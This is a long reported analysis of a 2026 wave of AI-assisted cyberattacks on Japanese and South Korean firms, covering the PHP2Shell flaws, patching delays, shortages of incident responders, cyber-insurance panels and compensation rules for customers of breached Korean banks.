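Nawa also warned about data at former contractors and in systems no longer in use. A company that inspects only its current systems will miss both. It can often fix the problem simply by deleting the data, but it first has to find the copies.

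Stolen passwords may have mattered more than the TrendAI cases suggest. Motoki Nishio, another of the experts, said that login details for almost all the victims had gone on sale shortly before the attacks. If he is right, patches alone would not have protected many of them, and they also needed two-factor authentication. His claim is hard to assess without a list of the victims he checked. Criminals also offer login details for many companies that never suffer a known break-in.

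Blocking the attackers' servers became less practical as their number grew. In October the South Korean authorities gave firms 28 addresses to block. By mid-November a Japan-led investigation had found about 1,000 servers probably used in AI-driven attacks since October, according to The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026). JPCERT/CC, which coordinates Japan's response to computer incidents, was tracking 600 to 700 of them. Most held ARTEX or similar tools, which the attackers used to look for weaknesses and steal configuration files. These files hold a program's settings and often passwords, so a company should keep them out of website visitors' reach and change every password in a file that leaks.

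### The attackers and the language barrier

Tom Kellermann, TrendAI's vice-president for AI security and threat research, thinks Russian-speaking criminal groups such as LockBit and Qilin were behind many of the attacks and suspects that they sometimes work with North Korean hackers, according to *Japan's Cyberattack Surge Tests Its Push to Strengthen Defenses* (Anderson, O'Neill and Gale, 2026). But TECH+ reports that the three sets of servers in TrendAI's own study all had traces of Chinese.

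Kellermann's account and the study's can both be true. He was describing a whole year of attacks on Japan, and LockBit and Qilin are best known for ransomware, while the study covers three operations against websites. Chinese text on a server is also weak evidence about its user, because ARTEX and some other tools come from Chinese developers and anyone can run them.

The distinction affects what a company should fix first. Against a ransomware gang, it most needs backups that the intruder can't reach. Storing fewer records and cutting off anyone who downloads too many protects better against the theft of a customer list, which backups don't prevent.

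Many experts also believe AI has removed the protection the Japanese language once gave. Nobuo Miwa, president of the Tokyo security firm S&J, told Reuters that AI had largely erased language and other barriers for foreign hackers. News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks* says the language barrier had made Japanese companies difficult targets. For example, the first attacker's system in the TrendAI study could produce fake login pages in Japanese.

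The language barrier probably helped most against fraud aimed at people. Employees used to recognize foreign scammers by their clumsy Japanese, but training them to look for odd phrasing is now close to useless. Companies are better protected if staff confirm unusual requests by calling a number they already know and use a login method that won't work on a fake page. The language barrier never protected servers with unpatched flaws, because the software is the same in every country.

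The extortion gang Qilin has called Japan's computer security among the weakest in the world, according to News On Japan's *Japan's Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Exposed as AI-Powered Attacks Rise*. Qilin gains from frightening future victims, so its claim is poor evidence about Japanese security, but it does suggest that the gang will attack Japan again.

### What the victims could change

**Daiwa Securities** lost 220,000 records through the IT vendor Scala Communications, whose systems it could not patch itself. A client can give such a vendor less data, require it to delete old records, and be ready to cut the connection quickly. Takahide Kiuchi, an economist at Nomura Research Institute, told Sim and Teo that companies must find the single points of failure among their outside services, strictly limit partners' access and plan how to continue without them. Daiwa's clearest defensive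 step in October was to suspend some services on the 22nd for emergency maintenance of its own systems, because of newly published flaws in the programming language PHP.

Clients of SoftBank's subsidiary IDC Frontier needed different defenses, because they were cut off by ransomware at IDC Frontier itself. Stricter logins at those clients would not have kept them running. They needed a second supplier or a way to work by hand, and Nissui, which had to halt shipments, evidently had neither ready at the necessary scale. The internal affairs minister, Hisayuki Fujii, drew the same lesson from the attack on the emergency-alert supplier Arcadia, saying on 16 October that local governments must have several ways to send out disaster information and not rely on one provider.

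Reuters reported no new defenses at **Lawson**, the third company it named as a victim.

In late October, hackers claimed to have published a large amount of sensitive customer information from **GMO Internet Group**'s currency-trading business, Anderson and colleagues report. Criminals exaggerate such claims, so this one doesn't establish how many customers were affected. The group also owns the security firm that found ARTEX on an attacker's server in Japan. On 3 November, ＠IT ran a headline asking why GMO had left a warning from that firm unaddressed. If the headline is fair, GMO had the expertise to find the weakness but failed to repair it, much like the South Korean banks that left known flaws unrepaired. After the break-in, the group asked the government for active cyber defense, in which the authorities disrupt attackers' machines.

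The October reports contain much more detail on what leaked than on how long the repairs took. Companies can take weeks to establish even the size of a leak. On 7 November, ＠IT reported that a leak at the retailer Muji had grown and might also involve its online store and credit-card data. Nawa had cautioned in early October that some of the new announcements concerned older break-ins, or wider damage from ones already known. A company that announces a leak in November may therefore have fixed the security weakness in September, or may still be looking for it.

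### The PHP flaws of 21 October

The best record of how quickly Japanese companies could act comes from late October, when a major flaw in PHP put nearly all of them at risk on the same night. PHP runs on a company's server, building web pages and exchanging data with databases. When a traveler looks up a booking, for example, a PHP program may fetch it from the database and put it on the page. Many other products also contain PHP (钱, 2026, *PHP重大漏洞致日本多网站暂停服务*), so a company can depend on it without knowing.

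On 21 October the PHP developers disclosed two critical flaws in how the language handles memory. Under certain conditions, the flaws, which became known as PHP2Shell, let an attacker run their own programs on a company's server without logging in. AiSeek's *PHP Releases Emergency Fixes on Oct. 21 for 2 Critical Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives each a severity score of 9.2 out of 10.

Researchers using AI had found that the flaws were dangerous. Sabin (2026), in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, credits an OpenAI model and calls the find one of AI's most consequential security discoveries so far. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*, the researchers started with a two-year-old bug that had stumped human developers and had working attacks in two weeks. AiSeek says the flaws could affect PHP 5, released in 2004, and later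 versions. The two years probably count from the first report of the bug, and the faulty code is probably much older.

Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that OpenAI said AI had found the flaws before attackers did. This is plausible but very hard to prove, because it depends on what criminals did not know. Constantin's headline puts the flaws in 70 percent of websites, but that is roughly the share of websites with a known server language that use PHP. How easily an attacker could take over any one of them depended on its version and settings.

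The patches arrived at 11 p.m. Japanese time on 21 October, according to News On Japan's *PHP Security Flaw Forces Shutdowns Across Japan, Including Takaichi's Website*. The developers had brought the release forward. GMO published stopgap advice the same day for operators who could not wait for the patches.

That night and the next day, many Japanese organizations took services offline themselves. The table combines accounts from 钱 and Xinhua's *No damage from PHP vulnerabilities reported in Japan* (2026).

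| Organization | Emergency measure, 21–22 October |
|---|---|
| Mizuho Bank | Emergency maintenance |
| MUFG Bank | Emergency maintenance; some services stopped, including online applications for investment trust accounts |
| Daiwa Securities | Emergency maintenance; some services suspended |
| Zensho | Apps for the Sukiya and Hama-sushi restaurant chains suspended from Wednesday night |
| West Japan Railway | About 60 group websites suspended |
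| Shikoku Railway | Website pages closed in stages, including train information; some bookings unavailable |
| Skymark Airlines | No refund or rebooking requests accepted |

The banks' measures did not stop payments. The Japanese Bankers Association said it had found no effect on settlement between banks, which runs on other systems. Government sites also closed, including parts of the finance and health ministries' sites. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's website as a lawmaker went down on Wednesday night and was back on Thursday morning. This was one of the few repairs whose length is known.

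Japan did not overreact by international standards. The Netherlands shut down even DigiD, the login its residents use for public services, and Finland stopped all its government's public online services, according to *PHP脆弱性、海外では“政府サイトごと停止”も オランダの電子認証やWikipedia関連サービスなどにも影響* (林, 2026). *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that a closed website was a sign of caution and did not mean anyone had broken in.

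On 22 October the government's spokesman, Minoru Kihara, said it had received no reports of damage. But he spoke less than a day after the patches, and a company can take weeks to notice an intruder.

### The race between patch and attack

A patch protects the companies that install it but endangers those that don't, because anyone can compare the repaired program with the old one and see roughly where the flaw is. Attackers then try to build a working attack before companies install the patch. AI speeds up the attackers' work, but it can also speed up the repair. Popular AI says defenders used AI to help test the PHP fixes.

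Attackers quickly began trying to exploit the flaws after their disclosure. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, counted millions of attempts, AiSeek reports. The News International's *Japan plans cyberattack simulation as PHP vulnerabilities raise security concerns* (2026) also reports millions of attempts worldwide that week. One automated program can make thousands of attempts, and most fail, so these figures show how hard attackers were trying but are a poor measure of the damage. The US government's cybersecurity agency added the flaws to its list of those that attackers are known to exploit, according to Paganini's site, Security Affairs.

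Defenders have more to do than attackers. A company must find every copy of PHP it uses, including copies inside other suppliers' products, and check that the patch doesn't break its programs before installing it. Suppose a group has 60 websites, about as many as West Japan Railway suspended, and a team needs two hours to test and patch each one. Three teams working around the clock would need 40 hours, so a site near the end of the list would stay exposed for about a day and a half. An automated attacker can try all 60 sites within minutes.

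If the group instead takes all 60 sites offline first and reopens each one after patching it, outside attackers can't reach an unpatched site, but the group loses up to 40 hours of business on each. A shutdown doesn't remove an intruder who got in earlier, so the teams must also look for signs of one. Deciding whether to shut down is harder for a booking system than for a page of company news. A company that closes its online shop as a precaution may also have to bear the lost profit itself, if its cyber policy pays only after an actual intrusion or failure.

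On 6 November, 16 days after the patch came out, ＠IT reported that 29 million of 46 million machines running PHP remained vulnerable. A count like this can be too high if it relies on version numbers, since some suppliers fix a program without changing its version number. Even if half of the 29 million were false alarms, almost a third of the machines would still have been vulnerable.

### What the government asked of companies

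The government had expected attacks of this kind. On 19 June it published a draft revision of its national AI plan that called for stronger defenses against attacks using advanced AI, continued alerts to operators of critical infrastructure and inspections of important government systems, according to Computer Weekly. The Financial Services Agency, which regulates banks and brokerages, had already issued detailed cybersecurity guidelines in October 2024, telling them to keep track of their systems, fix weaknesses and manage the risks from outside suppliers.

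During the wave, companies mostly received warnings and advice. On 8 October the digital transformation minister, Toshiharu Furukawa, convened ministries and agencies, and the National Cybersecurity Office planned to issue warnings to businesses. South Korea had given financial firms deadlines at its emergency meeting four days earlier. A warning can reach every company in the country within a day, but the companies that most need it often have nobody to read it. JPCERT/CC had already published an alert by 8 October, and Kawaguchi told ＠IT that companies should read it.

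The advice became more specific with the PHP flaws, when Kihara urged website operators to install the patches as soon as possible or take the affected pages offline until they could. Two weeks later, South Korea's financial regulator made a similar shutdown compulsory for the firms it regulates. It remained a request in Japan, where many large companies had acted before Kihara spoke.

On 23 October, Japan's industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, announced plans for a team that will simulate attacks with AI to find weaknesses before criminals do, according to AsiaOne's *Japan to simulate cyberattacks as PHP flaws roil global internet* (2026). The team will consist of ethical hackers, who break into systems with permission. EconoTimes' *Japan Plans AI Cybersecurity Team After Critical PHP Flaws* (2026) adds that it will be based at a government-affiliated agency. As with South Korea's unannounced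 test attacks, the team will help only the companies it has time to test, and only if they fix the weaknesses it finds.

Martins (2026) reports in *A spate of cyber attacks has rocked Japan* that the ruling party wanted to move faster and called for an emergency taskforce to strengthen AI defenses. Anderson and colleagues report that the crisis was also forcing Takaichi to speed up plans to raise Japan's cybersecurity to the level of its peers.

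Those plans build on the active cyber defense law that parliament passed in May 2025. The law, which takes effect in stages, lets the authorities analyze some internet traffic for signs of an attack and lets the police and military disable an attacker's server. Communications of the ACM's *Securing Japan from Online Attacks* describes the attacks that preceded the law, including a campaign that hit more than 200 victims from 2019 on and that police blamed on Chinese hackers.

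Under the law, operators of essential services, such as electricity, finance, railways and telecoms, must tell the government about certain important computer systems they install and report intrusions into them. In return, the government can warn them about attacks on others. Restaurant chains, karaoke operators and most online shops have no such duties, although they lost most of the records that leaked in October. They must still report serious leaks under the personal data law, but those reports come after the data has been stolen.

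Disabling servers would help these smaller companies without requiring them to do anything, which may be why GMO wanted it. But attackers can rent a new server within hours, and investigators found about 1,000 in six weeks. The authorities would have to work very quickly to do more than interrupt an attack.

### Does defense need a "breakthrough"?

Miwa thinks better routine security won't be enough. He told Reuters that attackers had "experienced a breakthrough" that made many old assumptions obsolete, and that defenses needed one too. He compared the volume of attacks on Japan to carpet bombing. Takayuki Sugiura, one of the experts in the ＠IT interviews, supports Miwa's point about attackers' progress. He says AI agents now break into systems better than ordinary security engineers do.

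Evidence from the September and October intrusions supports basic security measures. TrendAI found old systems and faulty settings both in cases where AI did everything and in cases where it did little. Kawaguchi and Nawa reached a similar view before anyone had confirmed ARTEX in Japan, and their advice applies whether or not AI was involved. Another expert, speaking anonymously, told ＠IT that companies can take the basic measures without spending money. That is true of closing an unused account but much less true of replacing an old booking system.

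This is still expert opinion, backed by a few cases. Nobody has published a count of the Japanese break-ins that a patch, a second login check or a deleted database would have prevented. The cases also involve attackers who carelessly left their servers open to researchers. More skillful attackers may use methods that basic fixes don't stop.

The PHP flaws are the best evidence for Miwa's argument. Until 21 October, any company, however large or diligent, could follow every rule and still run a server that an attacker with the right knowledge could take over. AI used by defenders revealed the danger and gave the developers time to prepare a patch. Miwa had called for this kind of breakthrough less than two weeks earlier.

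But the discovery protected only the companies that then acted on it, for example by installing a patch or closing a website. New AI tools can find flaws faster than most companies repair them, so companies now need to take these basic steps within hours and on every system they own. Some will need outside help, and their insurer is one source of it. クラウド Watch's *損保ジャパン・SOMPOリスク・TrendAIが連携、損保ジャパンのサイバー保険契約者にASMを提供* (2026) reported that from 1 December Sompo Japan would give its cyber policyholders a service that monitors for exposed systems.

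## How far attacks rose and why victims struggled to find investigators

A monitoring service like Sompo Japan's can find an exposed server before a criminal does, but companies that have already been breached need investigators, and by late October many could not get any. Attacks had clearly increased by then, though it is hard to say by how much because each published count covers different victims and different weeks.

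### Counts from Japan, South Korea and Marsh

TrendAI recorded 86 incidents in Japan in September, about 18 percent more than in August (roughly 73) and 37 percent more than in July (roughly 63), according to the Reuters report in Claims Journal. By the end of September, Japan had already had more incidents than in all of 2025. An extra 13 in one month could be chance, but a second monthly rise in a record year probably isn't. However, the count is too small to include every break-in in Japan, and it doesn't reflect how large each one was. The intrusion at the emergency-alert supplier Arcadia alone affected nearly 800 entities.

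South Korea's government counted 1,236 incidents in the first half of 2026, up 20 percent from a year earlier. Reports of ransomware rose 76.8 percent and those of denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops working, rose 56.7 percent. But server hacking fell. The autumn intruders mostly copied data from servers, so the category closest to their attacks was shrinking a few months earlier. The half-year total is therefore poor evidence that the bank break-ins continued an existing trend.

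Both counts end before October, but the insurance broker Marsh has figures for the worst weeks. Its clients reported 105 incidents in the last two weeks of October, up from 48 in the last two weeks of May, according to Claims Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026). A longer comparison would probably show a smaller rise, because most of the October period came after the PHP flaws became public on 21 October. Attacks also vary with the season, which a comparison with October 2025 would have taken into account.

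Marsh earns money by arranging cyber insurance, so it gains when companies worry about attacks. But in June it published claims data showing incidents in Europe falling, as Rosanes (2026) reported in *Europe cyber incidents fall, but severity keeps insurers cautious*.

### The Reuters survey

The broadest evidence on October is a Reuters survey of 16 incident-response, technology and insurance firms. Most reported large increases, and many put the rise between 30 and 100 percent. The table shows the main figures from Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026).

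| Firm | October 2026 | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| GuidePoint Security | Five times as many calls from regular customers for response teams | Not stated |
| Sygnia | Three times as many attacks | October 2025 |
| Cisco | More than twice as many incidents | 2026 average |
| Kroll | Up 72% | October 2025 |
| Arctic Wolf, eSentire, Veeam | Incidents or critical cases up by about two-thirds | October 2025 or a similar period |
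| LevelBlue | Up 60% | October 2025 |
| Rapid7 | Incidents up 41%, severe incidents level | October 2025 |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Up 27% | October 2025 |
| Sophos | Incidents flat, billable hours up 23% | October 2025 |
| Huntress | Incidents flat | October 2025 |

Averaging these numbers would be a mistake, because the size of a rise depends on the baseline. If a firm had 100 cases in October 2025, averaged 130 a month in 2026 and had 170 in October 2026, it could truthfully report a rise of 70 percent over the previous October or 31 percent over the 2026 average.

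Calls are also a weaker measure than cases. A frightened company may call about a break-in that never happened, and a victim who can't get help from one firm will try several others, each of which records a request. GuidePoint's fivefold rise and the threefold rise in requests at the cloud security company Wiz could both include such calls. A count of completed cases can be too low, because a firm with no free staff can't take on more.

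All of these firms sell security, investigations or insurance, so alarm about attacks can increase their sales. The results from Sophos, Huntress and Rapid7 are especially useful because these companies had the same reason to report a surge. Christiaan Beek, a vice president at Rapid7, told Reuters that minor intrusions were spiking but that he was wary of claims that hackers with AI were overwhelming defenders. If the number of severe cases stayed level across the industry, insurers' costs should rise more slowly than the number of incidents. But a break-in that looks minor to an engineer can still be expensive if the intruder steals a few million customer records.

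The survey supports a large rise in October at many firms, but not all. It has much less evidence about Japan and South Korea, the two countries at the center of the attacks. Reuters drew on data and interviews from the United States, Israel, Europe and Japan, and its evidence on Japan is a remark by Mihoko Matsubara, chief cybersecurity strategist at the telecoms company NTT, that attacks there "have been skyrocketing."

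### How much of the rise came from AI

Meredith Schnur, who leads Marsh's cyber business in the United States and Canada, said the company could attribute "a significant number" of its clients' incidents to AI. She based this on signs that attackers were using AI tools to find weaknesses, but gave no number. CrowdStrike reported in August that attacks using AI had risen 89 percent in a year, according to Axios' *AI cyber threats give security leaders decision fatigue* (2026). But the number of attacks using AI can rise quickly even if the total doesn't, because criminals adopt new tools for attacks they would have made anyway.

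The strongest evidence for a large effect is a campaign that CrowdStrike described on 29 October. An attacker it calls VAPOR PANDA used ARTEX against more than 200 organizations in at least 14 countries over 11 days from 17 October. A human operator oversaw agents that worked on many targets at once. CrowdStrike confirmed further activity at only nine of the organizations, according to EconoTimes' *Incident Responders Report Capacity Strain; Research Tracks AI Intrusions* (2026). An AI agent can thus make many attempts that lead to far fewer known intrusions, but each targeted organization still has to spend time finding out whether anyone got in.

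AI also created work without any attacker using it. The disclosure of the PHP flaws, which came from AI-assisted research, set off a rush of checks. Sabin (2026) reported in *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* that staff at the security firm Armadin spent days sorting through hundreds of supposed attack programs for such flaws, and that many of the programs didn't work.

Attacks also rose for other reasons. Beek said attack volume had climbed all year, while Google's investigators date their cases involving ARTEX and similar tools from late August. Justin Timothy of GuidePoint told Sabin that ransomware gangs had already returned from a summer lull before October. Older weaknesses also remained common. Mushahwar and Overton write in *Frontier AI Models and Cybersecurity Readiness* that Unit 42, the research and response team of Palo Alto Networks, found that weak control of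 logins and accounts played a part in nearly 90 percent of the more than 750 major incidents it analyzed.

AI probably caused a substantial part of October's rise. The tools spread just before it, and researchers caught attackers using them on hundreds of targets. Nobody has measured how much of the rise AI caused. To measure it, responders would have to record in every case whether the attacker used AI, and estimate how many of the AI-assisted attacks would have happened without it.

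### Victims who could not get help

On 29 October an Asian client reported a breach to Sygnia, an Israeli incident response firm, which had nobody to send. An American company facing a ransom demand, a cryptocurrency company and several European companies called the same day, and Sygnia turned them all away. Its chief executive, Guy Segal, said it had rejected as many victims that day as it had from January to June.

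Other large firms were also full. EconoTimes, citing NBC News, reports that executives at Mandiant, CrowdStrike and Kroll said some organizations had failed to get emergency help. It adds that NBC did not say how many. Le Fil IA's *Submergées par les cyberattaques, les pontes de la cybersécurité refusent des clients* (2026) goes further, reporting that Mandiant's technology chief says responders turn down most of the companies that contact them. AI agents wrote that summary and no person read it before publication, so the EconoTimes account is safer to rely on. *Cyberattack responders are booked up as agentic AI attacks surge* (Hogg, 2026) reports that in mid-November Greg Davison, who was taking calls from companies under attack, still found the response firms he tried at capacity.

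Sygnia's account is more believable than a general warning about demand because the firm turned down paying work. Still, a response firm that says it can't take new clients may also be advertising, since the news encourages companies to sign a contract in advance.

Each case needed more work, which made the shortage worse than the number of incidents alone would have. Troy Bettencourt, who leads incident response at Palo Alto Networks, told Sabin that investigations one consultant could once handle now take teams of five to 20 people. At Sophos, billable hours rose 23 percent while the number of incidents stayed flat. Palo Alto moved staff from other projects, but its subcontractors were fully booked too. Marsh said on 12 November that incidents were growing faster than response firms could hire and train people.

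### How delay makes a loss larger

An intruder can keep working while the victim waits for an investigator. CrowdStrike found that intruders took 29 minutes in 2025 to move from one system to another, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Attacks Skirt Corporate Defenses With AI, Cloud Intrusions* (2026). In the fastest cases Unit 42 investigated, intruders were copying data out within 72 minutes of getting in. An investigator who arrives the next morning is too late to stop such a theft, but may still prevent another one or a ransomware attack.

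Intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before, according to HaystackID's *Twenty-Two Seconds to Hand Off*, which summarizes figures from Mandiant. Espionage and North Korean workers with false identities caused much of that increase. The median covers only the time before discovery, so any wait for an investigator is additional.

Recovery also starts later, because a company can switch off its systems by itself but can't safely restore them until somebody knows how the intruder got in and which backups are clean. If it guesses wrong, it may restore the intruder's access along with its data. Recovery is slow even in ordinary times. In a survey of 3,200 IT and security managers for the data-protection company Cohesity, about three-quarters of the organizations whose business had been interrupted and that had suffered a serious attack missed their own recovery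 target. On average they took nearly twice as long as planned, Hinton (2026) reported in *Recovery Took Twice As Long As Planned. Nobody Priced For That*.

A week's delay can be very expensive. Jaguar Land Rover stopped making cars at its main British plants for about five weeks after an attack in August 2025 and lost £50 million a week, according to Stewarts' *Cyber The Policyholder Review* (2026). A shortage of responders didn't cause that stoppage, but each extra week spent waiting for one would have cost the company another £50 million.

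Fees rise as well, because a firm with more callers than investigators can charge more per hour, and a case that has spread to more systems takes more hours. Sophos's figures are evidence that cases take longer, but there is little public evidence yet on hourly rates.

The hypothetical online shop described earlier lost $350,000 in profit. Over six days, that would be almost $60,000 a day. A five-day wait for investigators would add about $300,000, and a 25% increase in its $400,000 bill for investigators and lawyers would add another $100,000. The customers' lawsuit had already pushed the shop's costs over its policy limit, so it would have to pay the extra $400,000 itself. Without the lawsuit, its costs would have stayed under the limit and the insurer would have paid the extra amount.

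Paying a ransom didn't necessarily end the wait. Segal said the American company that Sygnia turned away gave in to the gang's demands, and the criminals replied, "We are too busy currently. Please wait patiently."

### Insurers' panels and retainers

An insurer's list of approved response firms is called a panel. Reed Smith's *When systems go dark* explains that under a typical policy, panel firms can do both the investigation and the rebuilding. At the US cyber insurer Coalition, lawyers on the panel guide the response and hire the investigators. A victim whose insurer has a panel doesn't have to search for a reputable firm and can avoid much of the argument over whether the insurer will accept the firm's bill.

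But putting a response firm on a panel doesn't reserve its investigators' time. Kroll's *Cyber Insurance Services* lists the company on more than 50 insurers' panels. If one customer from each of 50 insurers called in the same week, and each case needed five investigators, Kroll would need 250. Even if an insurer has spread its policies across many countries and industries, its customers may all depend on the same few response firms.

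A retainer is a contract that a company signs with a response firm before an incident. It settles the terms and often includes credits for preventive work. Marsh says retainer clients may get priority, while companies without a retainer may get help only if the provider has room. A retainer is therefore better protection against a shortage than a panel, especially if the contract sets a maximum response time. It can still fail if too many clients call at once, and GuidePoint's fivefold increase came from its regular customers. If the retainer firm isn't on the insurer's panel, it may also need the insurer's approval.

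Insurers have made more progress on paying responders quickly. In June Marsh announced terms with AIG, Beazley, Canopius, CFC and QBE that let insurers pay approved response firms directly, so clients don't have to pay upfront. A busy firm may prefer a client whose insurer will pay the bill, but the agreement doesn't increase the number of investigators.

### Whether insured companies in Japan and South Korea got help sooner

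No public figures appear to compare how long insured and uninsured companies in either country waited for an investigator. Reuters didn't say which country Sygnia's rejected Asian client was in or whether the client had insurance. Insurers could answer the question from their own files, which should show when a customer reported an incident and when an investigator started work.

From 1 September, companies that bought cover through Marsh in Asia outside China could have the insurer Resilience scan their internet-facing systems and warn them about serious weaknesses at no additional cost, according to Hinton (2026), in *Marsh And Resilience Bundle Threat Hunting Into Asia Cyber Insurance*. Resilience says clients have historically fixed 77 percent of the problems it raised. The service may prevent some break-ins, and so some calls for help, but it doesn't give clients priority with investigators.

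Timing and regulation may have mattered more than insurance in getting South Korean banks help from investigators. Shinhan called in outside specialists in early October, weeks before Sygnia ran out of people, and the authorities sent their own investigators to financial firms that reported a breach, whether or not they were insured. Japanese restaurants and shops had no financial regulator to send investigators, so they probably depended more on private responders.

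## Who compensates the customers of breached South Korean banks

The breached banks could find out within days whose data they had lost. Working out what they owed those people was harder, because banks and their insurers normally pay only after someone shows that the leak caused harm.

### What the banks promised

The banks quickly promised to compensate customers. On 6 October, 박 reported that they would fully compensate those who suffered harm, but still had to agree with regulators on what counted as harm and how customers would claim. Shinhan's chief executive, Jung Sang-hyuk, also promised full compensation in a public apology, according to NewsTomato. The heads of KB Kookmin, Shinhan and Hana repeated the promise in parliament on 19 October, according to 이데일리's *KB국민·신한·하나은행장 "정보유출 고객 2차 피해 시 전액 보상* (2026).

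The pledge to parliament covers what South Koreans call secondary harm, a loss that follows when a criminal uses the leaked data. For example, a caller might claim to work for Shinhan, quote a customer's real income and loan limit, and persuade her to pay 5 million won in advance for a cheaper loan. Shinhan has promised to reimburse the full amount if it accepts that the caller got those details from its leak. The pledge offers nothing to customers whose data was stolen but who never get such a call. Lawmakers urged the banks to consider paying people for the leak itself, but this was still undecided after the hearing.

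The banks had an obvious reason to prefer the narrower promise. It costs them nothing unless a fraud follows and the customer can connect it to the bank, whereas compensation for the leak itself would go to every customer whose data leaked. Four days after the hearing, a reporter who had covered it, 임 (2026), complained in the column *4년 만에 나란히 선 은행장들이 남긴 것* that parliament had summoned five bank heads and still failed to learn how they would make harm easier to prove or what standard they would use to decide compensation.

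The regulators tried to reduce the number of fraud victims. On 6 October the Financial Services Commission and the supervisor warned the public about phishing and loan scams and began a one-month special response. Financial firms had to run help desks and look more closely at online loan applications, new accounts and large transfers that involved stolen data. These checks may well have stopped some frauds, but the special response was planned for only a month, and a thief can use a national identity number for years.

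### Why a customer can rarely prove the link

To recover money lost to a scam, a customer has to show that her data was in the leak, that the criminal got it from there, and that it helped the scam succeed. She can prove the first point with the bank's notice, if she received and read it. But Han Byung-do, the governing party's floor leader, said many customers did not properly know that their data had leaked, according to *한병도 "5대 은행 해킹, AI 탓으로만 돌릴 수 없어"* (라, 2026).

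Most claims are likely to fail because it is hard to prove where the criminal got the data. The online retailer Coupang and the mobile carrier SK Telecom have also had large leaks, so a scammer could have got a customer's name and phone number from several places. Criminals merge and resell stolen lists, so even if the police catch the scammer, he may not know which company first lost the data.

Some leaked details are better evidence than others of where a caller got a customer's data. Shinhan's leak included loan limits the bank had calculated for each applicant, which few other companies would have. A caller who quotes an applicant's exact limit probably has data from the Shinhan leak. KB Kookmin's leak consisted mostly of names, phone numbers and addresses, which could have come from many sources.

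A customer's claim depends heavily on evidence the bank holds, because the best record of what left the bank, and when, is in its own logs, which customers can't see. At the hearing, Kim Yong-man, a governing-party lawmaker, raised suspicions that KB Kookmin had deleted logs of the incident and that someone had ordered a cover-up. The bank's head, Lee Hwan-ju, replied that he had neither heard of such an order nor given one, according to 임 (2026), in *4년 만에 모인 5대 은행장…해킹 사과·이자 장사 해명 '진땀'*. The allegation remains unproven.

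### What the law already requires the bank to prove

South Korean law already puts part of the burden of proof on the company. Under the Personal Information Protection Act, a company that leaks data is liable unless it proves that it acted neither negligently nor intentionally. Customers can also ask for statutory damages of up to 3 million won (about $2,200), which a court sets without proof of a specific loss. 조 (2026) explains both rules in *은행권 '해킹 피해'에 집단소송 움직임…1인당 배상액 얼마나*.

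A customer who lost 20 million won to a scammer needs more than statutory damages, and she then has to prove much more:

| Disputed point | Claim for statutory damages | Claim for money lost to fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Did her data leak? | Customer, usually with the bank's notice | Customer, usually with the bank's notice |
| Was the bank at fault? | Bank must prove it was not | Bank must prove it was not |
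| Did the leak cause the loss? | No proof of a specific loss needed, but a court can refuse if there was clearly no harm | Customer |
| How much is due? | Court decides, up to 3 million won | Customer |

In October, politicians spoke of lifting the burden of proof from customers. The biggest change they could make was therefore to stop requiring customers to prove that the leak led to the fraud.

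The banks may struggle to show that they were not at fault. Shinhan took 15 hours and 26 minutes to notice the attack and Hana took 41 hours and 44 minutes, according to figures that a lawmaker released at the hearing. KB Kookmin was first attacked on 27 September, lost 81 customers' data in another attack on the 29th, and took about 80 hours to confirm signs of a leak. *5대 은행장, 4년 만에 국감 증인 동시 출석…해킹 사고·보안 투자 도마* (이, 2026) also reports that 109 of the weaknesses that penetration tests had found at 20 banks over five years remained unrepaired. None of this proves negligence in a particular break-in, since the 109 weaknesses may be at other banks or in systems the intruder did not use, but customers' lawyers could use it to question the banks.

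Even customers who win in court often get only 100,000 won each, about $75. Courts awarded that amount after leaks at three credit-card companies in 2014, the online shop Interpark in 2016 and the travel agency Mode Tour in 2024. In December 2025 the Supreme Court rejected a claim for 300,000 won against the operator of the website Happy Campus. It held that statutory damages were not meant for cases where there was clearly no harm, and that judges should consider what kind of data leaked, whether outsiders could have seen it and whether further harm was likely.

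By that test, Shinhan's customers have a fairly good case, because incomes and loan limits are sensitive and useful to scammers. The 89 affected Hana customers may have a better one. Their leak included national identity numbers together with names, addresses and employers, according to 도, while the identity numbers in KB Kookmin's leak were encrypted.

In early October, a Seoul law firm was recruiting Shinhan customers for a lawsuit that would seek between 100,000 and 300,000 won each. Joining costs 10,000 won, and the firm keeps 10 percent of any award, so a customer who wins the usual 100,000 won would end up with 80,000, or roughly $60. Many customers won't join, and those who don't will get nothing from the case. South Korea has had a class-action law since 2005, but it covers only securities cases such as accounting fraud and share-price manipulation (이, 2026, *10만원 받으면 끝인가"...銀해킹 계기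 '전면 집단소송법' 부상*).

Mediation is cheaper than a lawsuit, but it works only if both sides accept the result. One official panel proposed that Coupang pay each victim 100,000 won, and another proposed that SK Telecom pay each victim 300,000 won, but both companies refused.

### The two compulsory policies

South Korean law requires financial firms to be able to pay for two kinds of liability. Most meet this requirement with insurance, though the law also lets them set aside reserves.

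Personal data liability insurance pays damages that a company legally owes to people whose data it leaked. As of 2025, the privacy law required companies to carry it if they had annual revenue of at least 1 billion won and held data on at least 10,000 people. The minimum coverage limit was higher for larger companies, ranging from 50 million to 1 billion won. The insurer pays only once the company is liable to someone, usually through a judgment or a settlement that the insurer accepts.

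The Electronic Financial Transactions Act makes banks, card companies, payment firms and other financial businesses responsible for certain losses in electronic payments, such as when a thief forges a customer's login, or breaks into a system to steal it, and then empties the account. The firm can refuse to pay some or all of the loss if the customer was grossly careless. The firm's insurance policy covers what it owes the customer, and in 2025 a large commercial bank needed at least 2 billion won of cover.

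Neither policy clearly covers the most likely harm from the autumn leaks, in which a scammer persuades a customer to transfer money herself. The electronic-transactions policy will often not apply because nobody has forged or stolen her login. The personal-data policy could apply, but only if she can link the scam to the leak. Some companies also buy voluntary package policies, but these too generally pay only for liability the company has.

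### Seventy billion won of cover and no payouts

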